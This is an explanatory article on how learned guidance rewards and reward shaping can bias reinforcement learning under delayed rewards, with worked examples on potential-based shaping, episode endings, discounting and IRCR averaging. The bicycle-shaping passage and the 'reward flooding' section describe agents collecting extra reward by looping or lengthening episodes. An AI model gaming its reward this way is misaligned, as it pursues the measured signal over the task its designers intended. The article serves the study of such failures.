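# How learned guidance rewards can bias reinforcement learning when rewards are delayed

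## What is a guidance reward, and why do delayed rewards call for one?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. In many tasks the reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2020) gives the example of chemical synthesis, where the yield mostly becomes known at the last step. A guidance reward is a reward for each step, learned from the agent's own past episodes, which the agent receives in place of the delayed reward or on top of it. It can speed up learning a great deal, but it also changes what the agent maximises, so the behaviour that earns the most guidance reward may not earn the most reward from the task itself.

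### The basic concepts, in a watch-repair shop

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a well-known method for delayed rewards, illustrates the difficulty with the example of a pocket-watch repairer who must decide, for each brand, whether a repair is profitable. Selvakumar (2026) simulated this example in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* as a task in which a single decision at the start determines a return that arrives 50 steps later.

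At every step, the agent observes a state, which consists of the watch's brand, whether it runs, and how far the parcel has travelled. It then takes an action, either repairing the watch or turning it away. The agent acts according to a policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. The reward is delayed if the agent receives zero until the buyer pays, and then receives the sale price minus all repair and delivery costs as a single reward.

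The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which in the shop runs from a watch's arrival to the payment for it. Researchers often discount the return by multiplying each reward by γ, a number at or just below 1, raised to a power that grows with the reward's distance in time.

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

The true objective is the expected return under the reward that the task itself gives.

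The Q-value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. The action's advantage is its Q-value minus the average Q-value of the actions the policy might take in that state. If repairing a certain brand of watch brings in 10 on average and refusing it brings in 0, an agent that repairs half of these watches earns an average of 5 per watch, so repairing has an advantage of +5 and refusing has an advantage of −5. Many algorithms keep past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. The behaviour policy is the policy, or mixture of past policies, that produced the stored data.

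### What delay does to the two ways of estimating a Q-value

An agent with the correct Q-values would only have to pick the action with the highest one. In practice, it must estimate them, and its estimates can be biased (wrong on average) or have high variance (they change a lot from one batch of data to the next).

Monte Carlo estimation waits for the end of the episode and averages the returns of all the episodes in which the agent took the action in question. The average has no bias. Temporal-difference (TD) estimation does not wait. After each step it moves the old estimate a little towards the reward just received plus the current estimate for the next step:

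Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and the learning rate α sets the size of the update. Q-learning, the best-known variant, uses the highest Q-value in s′. Because the target contains an estimate, TD is biased while that estimate is wrong, but it has less variance because randomness in the rest of the episode does not enter the update.

When a reward is delayed, TD learning carries its effect back one step per episode. Arjona-Medina and colleagues work this out for an agent whose Q-values all start at zero. In the first episode, only the last state-action pair changes, by the learning rate α times the reward. The pair i steps earlier first changes at least i episodes later, by αⁱ⁺¹ times the reward. With a learning rate of 0.3 and a delay of ten steps, that is about two millionths of the reward. They conclude that the number of updates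 TD needs to correct its bias grows exponentially with the delay. However, their theorem gives only the size of the first update, and later updates grow as the values of the pairs closer to the reward are learned. They intend the exponential claim for agents that take random routes. For an agent that always takes the same route with a fixed learning rate, they cite an earlier result that TD is only "superquadratic".

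Monte Carlo estimates suffer differently. Arjona-Medina and colleagues write the variance V of a sampled return as a recursion:

V(s,a) = Var[r] + γ² ( E[V(s′,a′)] + Var[Q(s′,a′)] )

The variance at each step includes the expected variance at the next step. A storm in the delivery week therefore adds noise to the estimates for the repair decision weeks before and for every other state from which the parcel could have reached the storm. The number of states with raised variance grows exponentially with the delay at first, then linearly once nearly every reachable state is affected.

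Both effects appear in an experiment from the same paper. Only the agent's first action matters, and one of its two choices earns a bonus at the end. After that, the agent drifts at random through states that raise or lower the final reward, and these changes average out to zero. The table gives the number of episodes until the agent reliably made the right choice, as the mean and standard deviation over 100 runs.

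| Delay in steps | Monte Carlo | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,921 ± 7,550 | 66,141 ± 1,455 |
| 20 | 22,911 ± 19,149 | 171,572 ± 2,436 |
| 30 | 41,922 ± 36,618 | 305,894 ± 2,928 |
| 40 | 56,945 ± 54,150 | 466,531 ± 3,515 |

Q-learning is slow in every run, as expected when a bias shrinks at a fixed pace. Monte Carlo is faster on average, but its speed varies widely between runs. When the delay was four times as long, Q-learning needed about seven times as many episodes. That growth is more than proportional but far from exponential, and milder than the theory might suggest.

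Discounting adds another difficulty because it gives actions close to a reward a stronger learning signal than distant ones, whatever their relevance (*Beyond Temporal Proximity*, 2026). With γ at 0.99, a reward 50 steps away keeps 61 per cent of its weight, and one 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004 per cent. According to *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023), most methods rely on recency in some similar way, and so reinforce whatever the agent was doing just before the reward. Some training methods for language models avoid this by treating all steps alike, which is hardly better. Selvakumar describes an agent that completes tasks through a long series of tool calls, only a handful of which change anything relevant, yet the standard method in that comparison gives every token of the episode the same advantage.

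The problem persists with large neural networks. Gangwani and colleagues tested Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) on two simulated locomotion tasks, changing only the timing of the reward. SAC is a widely used algorithm that trains a policy together with a network that estimates Q-values from a replay buffer. With a delay of k, the agent receives nothing for k − 1 steps and then, at the kth step, the sum of the rewards from all k steps. Performance worsened as k grew. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* (Han, Ren and colleagues, 2021) cites this work as evidence that performance declines severely at a delay of only five steps, even in the simplest task.

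SAC learned no useful behaviour when the whole reward came at the end of the episode. Gangwani and colleagues also tried the usual blends of TD and Monte Carlo, which scored 626 and 566 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. An agent with a guidance reward scored 2,981.

### Where the guidance comes from

Researchers obtain guidance rewards in three main ways. Averaging methods, such as IRCR by Gangwani and colleagues, give each state-action pair the mean return of the past episodes that contained it. Regression methods train a network to predict an episode's return from its steps, then reward each step by its contribution to the prediction. RUDDER works this way, and *RREDCoT* (2026) adapts it to language models that reason at length before they answer. Classifier methods train a network to distinguish the agent's best past episodes from its current behaviour, then give a step more reward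 the more it looks like part of the best episodes.

Guidance takes data to learn. In Selvakumar's watch-repair task, RUDDER needed an average of 3,327 episodes, and 10,936 in one run, to learn a single yes-or-no decision.

It matters a good deal whether the guidance replaces the true reward or joins it. IRCR replaces it. The true return enters the averages, and after that the agent never trains on it directly, so nothing in the reward can overrule a misleading average. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026), a study of conversational agents, keeps the true reward and adds to it. Each turn t of a conversation receives

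r′ₜ = rₜ + Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁

where Φ, the potential, is a score of how well the conversation stands, fixed at zero before the first turn and after the last. A turn earns something when it raises the score. Without discounting, the additions cancel over the conversation, and the total is exactly the outcome reward. The cancelling is what protects the total here. A bonus that did not cancel could swamp the true reward even though the true reward was still there.

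### Objective bias, estimation bias and the failure to explore

A guidance reward has an objective bias when the best policy under it is not a best policy under the true objective. Suppose two brands of watch are equally common, and a repair makes 10 on one and loses 2 on the other. If the guidance reward doesn't depend on the brand, it gives the average, 4, for any repair. The best policy under it is then to repair every watch, which makes an average of 4 per watch. Repairing only the profitable brand would make an average of 5 across all watches.

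An agent has an estimation bias when its value estimates are systematically wrong, even if the reward it receives favors the right policy. Han and colleagues give an example with two-step episodes, each of which pays the sum of its step rewards at the end. Half the episodes start in state A, where the agent can earn 1 by going to D or 0.01 by going to C. The other half start in B, where the only move leads to D and gives a reward of −1. If the agent already follows the best policy, it always goes from A to D. Episodes through D then end in +1 and −1 equally often, so TD gives D a value of zero and the move to C looks better. The agent therefore abandons the best policy, even though the reward hasn't been changed.

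The estimation bias in this example arises because D does not record where the episode began, and more episodes under the same policy do not help. The slow bias in RUDDER's analysis is also an estimation bias, but it shrinks with more updates. Objective bias differs from both because it would remain even if the agent had perfect value estimates. Such an agent would go from A to D, but it would still repair the wrong watches in the shop.

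Guidance rewards address credit assignment, the task of learning how much each action influenced the outcome, rather than exploration. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task in which the agent must pick up a key to open a door with a reward behind it. If the agent never happens to do both, the problem is exploration, because its data contain no successes and no way of dividing up the return can help. If the data contain some successes but the agent still hasn't learned that the key mattered, the problem is credit assignment. Gangwani and colleagues make this distinction about their own setting, in which a signal arrives at the end of every episode, whereas in a hard exploration problem the typical episode returns zero.

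The distinction is less clear in practice. Pignatelli and colleagues say it is an open question how high the success rate in a method's data must be before the method starts to converge on an optimal policy. And because guidance is learned from past episodes, an agent that explored badly can end up with a guidance reward that encourages the wrong behavior.

### Faster learning, possibly of the wrong thing

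A designer who uses a guidance reward accepts some risk of objective bias in return for smaller estimation errors. This risk matters little when the agent learns nothing from the true reward and the guidance reward is only slightly wrong. The gain can be large. In experiments by Gangwani and colleagues, TD3, an algorithm similar to SAC, scored 235 on Hopper when rewards came only at the end of the episode, and 2,981 when it trained on guidance rewards. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, its score rose from −123 to 6,844.

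The risk is harder to measure. Gangwani and colleagues saw no harm in their own tests, though they concede that an unlucky behaviour policy could produce guidance that leads to unintended behaviour. Han and colleagues implemented IRCR for rewards that arrive every 20 steps and found that it did well on Hopper but badly on three other locomotion and reaching tasks. They "suspect" that misleading guidance biased the agent. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and poor value estimates or poor exploration could also explain the low scores. Testing for a biased objective requires finding the best policy under the guidance reward and scoring it under the true one, which is very hard with a simulated robot, though easy in the example with two brands of watch.

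## Which changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged?

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. They also rewarded the agent for making progress, to help it find the goal. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the progress reward repeatedly without reaching the goal. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, treats this as the canonical failure of reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to the task's own.

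Suppose the agent earns 1 for each metre it gets closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. It can then earn 5 per lap by circling 5 metres closer and 5 metres back. If it also lost 1 for each metre it moved away, every lap would total zero. For the undiscounted case, lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition that the extra rewards around any cycle of states should sum to zero.

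If the extra rewards around every loop of states add up to zero, every route between two states carries the same total extra reward. Each state can then be assigned a number, like a height on a hill, so that the extra reward for a step is the difference between the numbers of the two states it connects.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave this idea its general form. The designer chooses any function Φ of the state as the potential and adds the following reward to each step from s to s′:

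F(s,s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over n steps, the discounted sum of these extra rewards telescopes, because each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

In a task that never ends, with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the gaps between policies stay the same and the best policies stay the best. The unchanged gaps matter in practice because an agent with a neural network seldom finds an exactly optimal policy. A policy within 3 of the best shaped return is also within 3 of the best true return.

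The same argument works from any state, so the optimal Q-values of the shaped task are

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

With discounting, a cycle can still earn extra reward. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a state has a potential of −10. An agent that stays there receives 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 at every step, which resembles the bicycle's loophole, but its discounted total is 10. An agent that moves at once to a state with a potential of 0 and stays there gets the same total, because it receives 10 immediately and nothing afterwards. As Bahrpeyma points out, the theorem allows positive rewards around a cycle. It guarantees that no policy can raise its shaped return above another's by looping.

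A fixed potential acts as a first guess at the Q-values. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) cites a proof by Wiewiora that an agent with such a potential behaves exactly like an unshaped agent whose Q-values start higher by Φ(s). The proof applies to agents that keep their Q-values in a table and choose actions by the differences between them. These agents can still unlearn a bad potential, though it wastes time.

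### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also showed that adding any reward without the potential form may lead to suboptimal policies unless the designer can assume more about the task. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged.

Some bonuses that are not differences of potentials also leave the best policy unchanged. In the watch-repair shop, a bonus of 1 for repairing the profitable brand is one example. In another shop, where repairing that brand loses 0.50, the same bonus makes the repair look worthwhile. A designer who doesn't know which shop the agent is in can rely only on the potential form. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) extends the analysis and characterises the full set of transformations that preserve the best policies.

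Ordinary bonuses often fail to preserve the best policy. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models write extra rewards for grid-world puzzles. A common fault was "reward flooding", in which the extra rewards pile up whether or not the agent finishes the task. They warn that a bonus at every step can favour longer episodes. Suppose an agent can finish in one step for a reward of 5, or in ten steps for a reward of 3. With a bonus of 0.5 per step, the quick route earns 5.5 and the slow one earns 8.

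A bonus that the agent can collect only once is less dangerous, but Wang and colleagues note that it can still change which route the agent prefers. If a direct route earns 1 and a detour past a key earns 0.9, a single bonus of 0.2 for picking up the key raises the detour's total to 1.1, so the agent prefers the detour.

Such a bonus becomes safe if later deductions cancel it in full before the episode ends. Bahrpeyma reviews a construction called generalized reward matching, which allows any bonus in an episodic task on this condition. The deductions must account for discounting. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 3 at step 5 requires a deduction of 8.60 at step 15. The agent still receives the bonus early, but the return of every complete episode is the same as without it.

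### Two more general conditions

The theorem about potentials covers guidance that joins the true reward. Many guidance rewards replace the true reward, and these need some other justification.

One comes from the Q-values. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, prove that an agent will find the same best policy with any Q-values of the form

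Q̂(s,a) = Q(s,a) + δ(s)

where δ can be any function of the state alone. It raises or lowers all the actions in a state together, so their order does not change, and neither do their advantages. Potential-based shaping is the special case in which δ(s) is −Φ(s).

The watch-repair shop shows the difference between this kind of offset and a harmful one. The table gives the Q-values of repairing and refusing a watch of each brand. The third column adds 3 to both Q-values for the profitable brand and subtracts 7 from both for the other brand. The fourth column uses the guidance reward that gives 4 for any repair.

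| Brand | True Q-values (repair / refuse) | With an offset for each brand | With guidance of 4 per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable | 10 / 0 | 13 / 3 | 4 / 0 |
| Loss-making | −2 / 0 | −9 / −7 | 4 / 0 |

The third column gives badly wrong estimates of profit, but an agent that used them would still repair the first brand and refuse the second. The guidance in the fourth column changes the value of repairing but not the value of refusing. This error of 6 does no harm for the profitable brand, because repairing still has the higher value, but an error of the same size reverses the decision for the loss-making brand. An error that depends on the action is therefore dangerous only when it exceeds the difference in value between the actions, which the designer usually doesn't know.

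State-only offsets arise when an agent receives credit early. If the agent gets its 10 as soon as it repairs a watch, the Q-values for the delivery are all lower by 10, because the agent has already received that money and no action during the delivery can change it.

The other condition is that the two reward schemes are return-equivalent, meaning that every policy has the same expected return under both. They then have the same best policies, even if they give rewards at different times. RUDDER's guarantee depends on this condition.

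The condition must hold for every policy, not only the behaviour policy. Suppose the behaviour policy repairs every watch. Its true expected return is 4 per watch, and the guidance of 4 per repair also gives it 4. A policy that refuses every watch gets 0 under both. But the policy that repairs only the profitable brand has a true expected return of 5 per watch and gets only 2 under the guidance, because it repairs half the watches. Checking the totals only on data from the behaviour policy would show a perfect match and miss the objective bias.

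Lin and colleagues argue that their guidance reward does not change the goal of learning. They first show that it gives approximately the right expected return under the policy whose episodes they used to define it, but agreement under a single policy is too weak to support their conclusion. Their second argument, that the Q-values under their guidance differ from the true ones by approximately an offset that depends only on the state, is stronger. However, their algorithm learns the guidance from a replay buffer that also holds episodes from older policies, so the proof does not describe the algorithm exactly.

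### How the end of an episode can reverse a choice

The proof for potential-based shaping let the number of steps grow without limit. When an episode stops after n steps, the last potential remains in the sum, and the shaped return G′ is

G′ = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The agent's actions can determine where the episode ends, and therefore Φ(sₙ). Suppose γ = 1, the starting state has a potential of 0, and an episode can end in two ways. The first ending gives a reward of 1 and has a potential of 0, while the second gives a reward of 0.5 and has a potential of 1. With shaping, the first is worth 1 and the second 1.5, so the agent prefers the worse ending.

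Grześ (2017) illustrates the problem with a more extreme example in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. One ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the agent prefers the second ending at every discount factor above 10/99 (about 0.1), a range that includes any value practitioners are likely to use.

Ng and colleagues left the shaping reward undefined in goal states, where the agent no longer acts. Grześ points out that this is not enough, because the step into the goal uses the goal's potential. He had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on that last step, but this only moves the problem back one step. If the states just before the two endings have potentials of 0 and 1, the agent has already gained the difference by the time it reaches them.

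His solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. The last step then deducts the whole potential of the state before it, which cancels the guidance reward the agent has built up along the way. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0.5, the two endings return to their true values. The rule also applies to a state where a time limit cuts the episode off, although that state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. The study of conversational agents in the previous section followed this rule by fixing the potential at zero after the last turn. Giving all endings the same positive potential would not work as well, because with discounting it would reward the agent for finishing sooner.

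Setting the final potential to zero limits how well it can guide the agent. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, consider tasks with a reward only at the goal. If the final potential is always zero, all episodes that miss the goal from a given start have the same return, however close they came. The potential can still guide individual steps, but over whole episodes it gives the agent no lasting reason to prefer near misses.

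They therefore keep non-zero potentials at the end of an episode and accept that the best policy for the shaped task may not be the best for the original task. One learner trains on the shaped reward and decides how to explore. A second learner trains on the same experience with only the true reward, so the shaping affects its data but not its objective, and they keep its policy. They prove that the second learner converges to the best policy if its algorithm can learn from another policy's data and the exploring learner keeps trying every action.

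### Discounting can change the objective by itself

Researchers often judge an agent by its total reward but train it on a discounted return. Suppose the agent can take a reward of 2 now or a reward of 10 after 20 steps. The 10 gives the higher total. But with γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth only 10 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 1.22 at the start, so the agent takes the 2. It would take the 10 only if γ were above about 0.92.

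Now suppose a guidance reward gives the 10 at step 0, as soon as the agent makes the choice that leads to it. The total is the same, but the discounted value rises from 1.22 to 10, so the agent makes that choice instead of taking the 2. If the designer cares about the total, the guidance corrects an error that discounting introduced. If later rewards really are worth less, as they may be for a business that pays interest, the agent was right to take the 2 and the guidance biases the policy. Moving rewards in time without changing their total is therefore safe in general only for an undiscounted objective.

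Tessler and Mannor (2020) study this mismatch in *Reward Tweaking*. In their smallest example, going left gives a reward of 0.5 twice, and going right gives 0 and then 2. Going right has the larger total, but an agent prefers left whenever its discount factor γ is below 1/3. They also built a grid in which each step gives a reward of −1, except in a puddle, where it gives −0.5. Under the best policy, the agent walks to the goal for a total of −6.5. An agent with γ below about 0.7 stays in the puddle, for a total of −11.

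A higher discount factor would remove the mismatch, but Tessler and Mannor found that it also makes training less stable. On Hopper, performance fell when γ was either above or below 0.99. They prove that some substitute reward always makes the discounted problem agree with the total, although this reward may have to depend on time. For example, each reward can be divided in advance by the discount that will be applied to it. The 10 at step 20 becomes 82.3, which discounting turns back into 10. At step 100 the same correction would multiply a reward by more than 37,000, so it is hardly practical over long delays.

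Devlin and Kudenko stress that the discount factor γ in the shaping formula must be the one the agent uses in its own updates. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 moves from a state with a potential of 0 to one with a potential of 20, and stays there forever. The correct formula gives it 18 for the move and −2 for each step afterwards. These rewards have a discounted sum of zero. If the designer leaves γ out of the formula, the agent gets 20 for the move and loses nothing by staying, so it would give up a true reward of 5 elsewhere to make the move.

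### Potentials that change during learning

A potential that a system learns from data will change as more data arrive. Devlin and Kudenko prove that this need not affect the best policy, as long as each step uses the potentials that the two states had when the agent visited them:

F = γ Φ(s′,t′) − Φ(s,t)

Here t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in s and s′. Suppose that γ = 1 and that a state's potential is 5 when the agent enters but is updated to 2 before it leaves. The agent gained 5 for arriving, so it must lose 5 on leaving. Deducting the new value instead would leave it with a net gain of 3 for passing through. With the correct deduction, the sum telescopes as before, leaving the negative of the first state's potential at the start.

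They tested this in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. In one version, each state received a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time the agent entered it. In another, the random potential could be as large as the state's distance to the goal, so it tended to lead the agent away from the goal. Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes, the agents in both versions learned the 41-step route, though more slowly than an agent without shaping. The result shows that an agent's policy can converge while the potential is still changing. The test was otherwise mild, because the maze has a single goal and the agent kept its Q-values in a table.

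The timing is harder to get right with a replay buffer. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating stored steps. If the designer recomputes the potential of the state the agent entered but keeps the old value for the state it left, the terms no longer cancel, and the best policy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same. Recomputing both with the latest potential gives every stored step the form that Ng and colleagues proved safe. The agent then faces a series of tasks that all have the same best policy as the original task, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will learn that policy while the rewards keep changing.

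Müller and Kudenko (2026) take the second approach in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. They learn a potential from a vision language model's comparisons of images, set it to zero in terminal states, and recompute the shaping rewards in the buffer after each update. They cite the theorem on changing potentials in support, but if Bahrpeyma is right, the original theorem on fixed potentials applies to the recomputed data instead.

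A potential that depends on the action is riskier. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method in 2015 for turning any reward into differences of a potential that depends on the state, the action and the time. In 2022 Behboudian and colleagues showed that the converted reward can alter the best policy. The formula looks much the same, but the amount by which it shifts the Q-values can depend on the action as well as the state. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes and colleagues, 2024) adds that the first action of an episode remains optimal under the method, but later ones may not. To address the problem, Behboudian and colleagues reduced the weight of the extra reward to zero during training.

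### A checklist for guidance rewards

The third of these checks applies to any guidance. Guidance that replaces the true reward also has to pass the first or second, and guidance in the form of a potential has to pass the last three.

1. **Returns.** Does every policy have the same expected return under the guidance as under the true objective, apart from a constant that is the same for all policies? Agreement on the behaviour policy's data is not enough.
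2. **Q-values.** If the returns differ, does the guidance shift the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount?
3. **Discounting.** Does the comparison use the discount factor of the true objective, and does the agent train with that factor too?
4. **Form.** Is the addition exactly γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with the agent's own γ and a potential that does not depend on the action?
5. **Endings.** Is the potential zero wherever an episode can stop, including at a time limit?
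6. **Updates.** If the potential changes, does the agent lose on leaving a state what it gained on entering it? For stored data, do both potentials come from the same version?

A guidance reward that fails a check may still have the right best policy in a particular task.

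## How can averaging past returns mislead an agent?

IRCR, the averaging method of Gangwani and colleagues, replaces the true reward with an average of past returns. This guidance can mislead an agent when episodes differ in length, and when several past policies produced the stored data.

### Smoothing over trajectories

Researchers who want to maximise a difficult function often smooth it first by replacing its value at each point with an average over nearby points. Evolution Strategies, an older method, does this by adding random noise to a policy's parameters and averaging the returns of the noisy copies. Delayed rewards don't affect this method because it uses only the return of each whole episode, but it needs a lot of data because it doesn't use information about what happened at individual steps.

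Gangwani and colleagues average over trajectories instead. If R(τ) is the return of a trajectory τ (the sequence of states and actions in an episode), the smoothed objective for a policy π is

η(π) = E_{τ̂ from π} [ E_{τ from M(τ̂)} [ R(τ) ] ]

The policy produces a reference trajectory τ̂, and a related trajectory τ is sampled from a distribution M. This objective uses the return of τ instead of the return of τ̂. It would equal the true objective if τ were always τ̂.

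M picks the related trajectory in two stages. It first selects step t of the reference with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, so early steps are more likely. It then draws a trajectory at random from those in which the behaviour policy β took the same action in the same state. Apart from the constant factor 1 − γ, the smoothed objective becomes

η(π) = E_{τ̂ from π} [ g(s₀,a₀) + γ g(s₁,a₁) + γ² g(s₂,a₂) + … ]

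g(s,a) = E_{τ from β} [ R(τ), given that τ contains (s,a) ]

The first line is an ordinary discounted return with g in place of the task's reward, so any standard algorithm can maximise it. The second line defines the guidance reward g as the mean return of the behaviour policy's trajectories that contain the pair (s,a).

The related trajectory needs to share only one step with the reference and may otherwise be very different. A user of Evolution Strategies can reduce the noise until the smoothed objective is as close to the true one as needed. M has no such setting, so the gap between the two objectives depends on the task and on β.

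Gangwani and colleagues illustrate the guidance with a two-step task. The agent first takes action a₁ or a₂, both of which lead to the same state, and then ends the episode with a₃ or a₄. The return is 3 for a₁ followed by a₄ and 1 for the other three combinations. If the behaviour policy tries all four equally often, the guidance is 2 for a₁ and a₄ and 1 for a₂ and a₃. If it takes the best combination 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent, the guidance for a₁ and a₄ rises to 2.75. In both cases the agent correctly learns to take a₁ and then a₄.

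### The IRCR algorithm

A designer could collect the trajectories in advance with an exploratory policy, but it is hard to design one that covers a large task well. Iterative Relative Credit Refinement (IRCR) therefore uses the agent's own past episodes, so the behaviour policy is the mixture of all the policies the agent has followed so far.

In a small task, IRCR keeps a list of returns for each state-action pair. After every episode, it adds the episode's return to the list of each pair that occurred in it. The guidance for a pair is the mean of its list after rescaling each return R to a number between 0 and 1:

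(R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest returns the agent has received so far. A pair with an empty list has a guidance reward of 0, so an untried action starts with the same guidance as the worst episode. Meanwhile, the agent learns Q-values from the guidance rewards in the usual way.

In a task with continuous states, such as controlling a robot, the agent almost never meets the same state-action pair twice, so IRCR stores each step with the return of its own episode and uses that single return, rescaled, as the guidance reward. The averaging happens inside the neural network that estimates Q-values, because the network gives similar values to similar steps.

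Gangwani and colleagues call this uniform credit assignment, since every step of an episode gets the same credit from its return. They consider it a natural choice for a designer who knows nothing about which steps mattered. They also argue that only the relative sizes of the guidance rewards need to be right. This is true when the agent chooses between two actions that each end the episode immediately, but over several steps the agent adds up the rewards, so their absolute sizes also matter.

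### Episodes of different lengths

Suppose an agent has three actions at the start of an episode. The first ends the episode with a return of 1, and the second ends it with a return of 0. The third starts a ten-step route with a return of 0.5. The lowest and highest returns are 0 and 1, so rescaling leaves all three returns unchanged. Each of the ten steps therefore has a guidance reward of 0.5.

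| Choice | True return | Total guidance, γ = 1 | Total guidance, γ = 0.9 | Total if divided by length, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End at once, well | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| End at once, badly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten-step route | 0.5 | 5 | 3.26 | 0.5 |

The agent takes the long route and earns half the reward it could. More data cannot help because every average in the table is already exact, so the error is entirely objective bias.

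The choice also depends on the lowest return on record. If no episode had returned less than 0.5, rescaling would turn the long route's return into 0, and the agent would choose correctly. A single episode with a return of 0.4, even one that used neither route, would reverse the choice. Each step of the long route would then have a guidance reward of 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, for a total of 1.67.

This happens because subtracting R_min from the return shifts the guidance reward at every step, and the shift adds up over more steps in a long episode. The effect is stronger in tasks where each step has a negative reward. Suppose a robot receives −1 per step until it reaches its goal, so a 5-step route has a return of −5 and a 20-step route a return of −20. If the robot once wandered for 100 steps, R_min is −100. Each step of the short route then has a guidance reward of 1, and each step of the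 longer one 80/95, or about 0.84. Without discounting, the totals are 5 and 16.8, so the robot learns to take the longer route.

Dividing each rescaled return by the length of its episode removes the problem in both examples. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, show where this division comes from. They look for the step reward that, when multiplied by the number of steps in an episode, best predicts the episode's return. When all episodes have the same length T, the answer is the mean of R/T over the episodes that contain the step. IRCR's guidance, before rescaling, differs from this only by the constant factor T, which cannot affect the best policy. When lengths vary, the answer is a weighted mean of R/T that gives longer episodes more weight.

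The order of the two operations matters. If the designer divides by length before rescaling, the rescaling again changes each step's reward by a constant, which can bring back the preference for long or short episodes.

Some newer methods avoid the problem by design. *SpikeCredit* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides an episode's return among its steps so that the shares add up to the return. A long episode then receives no more total guidance than a short one with the same return, at least without discounting.

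### Data from several policies

The second failure can occur even when all episodes have the same length. In a variant of the two-step task, each action has its own reward: 1 for a₁, 0 for a₂, 0 for a₃ and 2 for a₄. The agent sees only the sum of the rewards it earns, at the end of the episode. The highest possible return is 3, from taking a₁ and then a₄.

Suppose two earlier policies each produced half of the stored episodes. One always took a₁, then a₃ 90 per cent of the time. The other always took a₂, then a₄ 90 per cent of the time. Before rescaling, the guidance for an action is its own reward plus the average reward from the other step in the episodes that include that action.

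| Action | Its own reward | Average reward from the other step | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| a₂ | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| a₄ | 2 | 0.1 | 2.1 |

The agent takes a₂ and then a₄, for a return of 2. Action a₂ has a higher average than a₁ only because the policy that chose it usually went on to take a₄. Statisticians call this confounding. Dividing by episode length halves every entry in the last column, so the agent's choices stay the same. If each stored step received half of its own episode's return, the parts would add up exactly to the return of every stored episode, but the agent would still prefer a₂.

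Han and colleagues derive a closely related error for agents that learn directly from delayed rewards. The estimated value of the last action before a reward includes the agent's average earlier earnings. If several policies produced the data, this average depends on the action, because different policies chose different actions. In the table, this average is 0.9 for a₃ and 0.1 for a₄, which reduces the apparent advantage of a₄ over a₃ from 2 to 1.2.

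The error would disappear here if a single policy had produced all the data and chosen its second action independently of the first. Both first actions would then have the same average from the second step, and the guidance for a₁ would exceed that for a₂ by exactly 1. But the data in IRCR come from a mixture of policies, because the agent's policy changes as it learns.

Even a single policy can produce misleading averages when actions lead to different states. Suppose one first action leads to a state where the agent can choose between returns of 10 and 0, and the other leads to a state where the return is always 8. If the data come from random choices, the guidance rewards on the best route are 5 and then 10, a total of 15. On the other route they are 8 and 8, a total of 16, so the agent chooses the route that returns 8. This happens because the average for the first step includes the random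 policy's later bad choices, which a better agent would not repeat.

### When new data correct the averages

IRCR keeps adding episodes, so an early mistake need not last. Whether it does depends on what the agent tries next.

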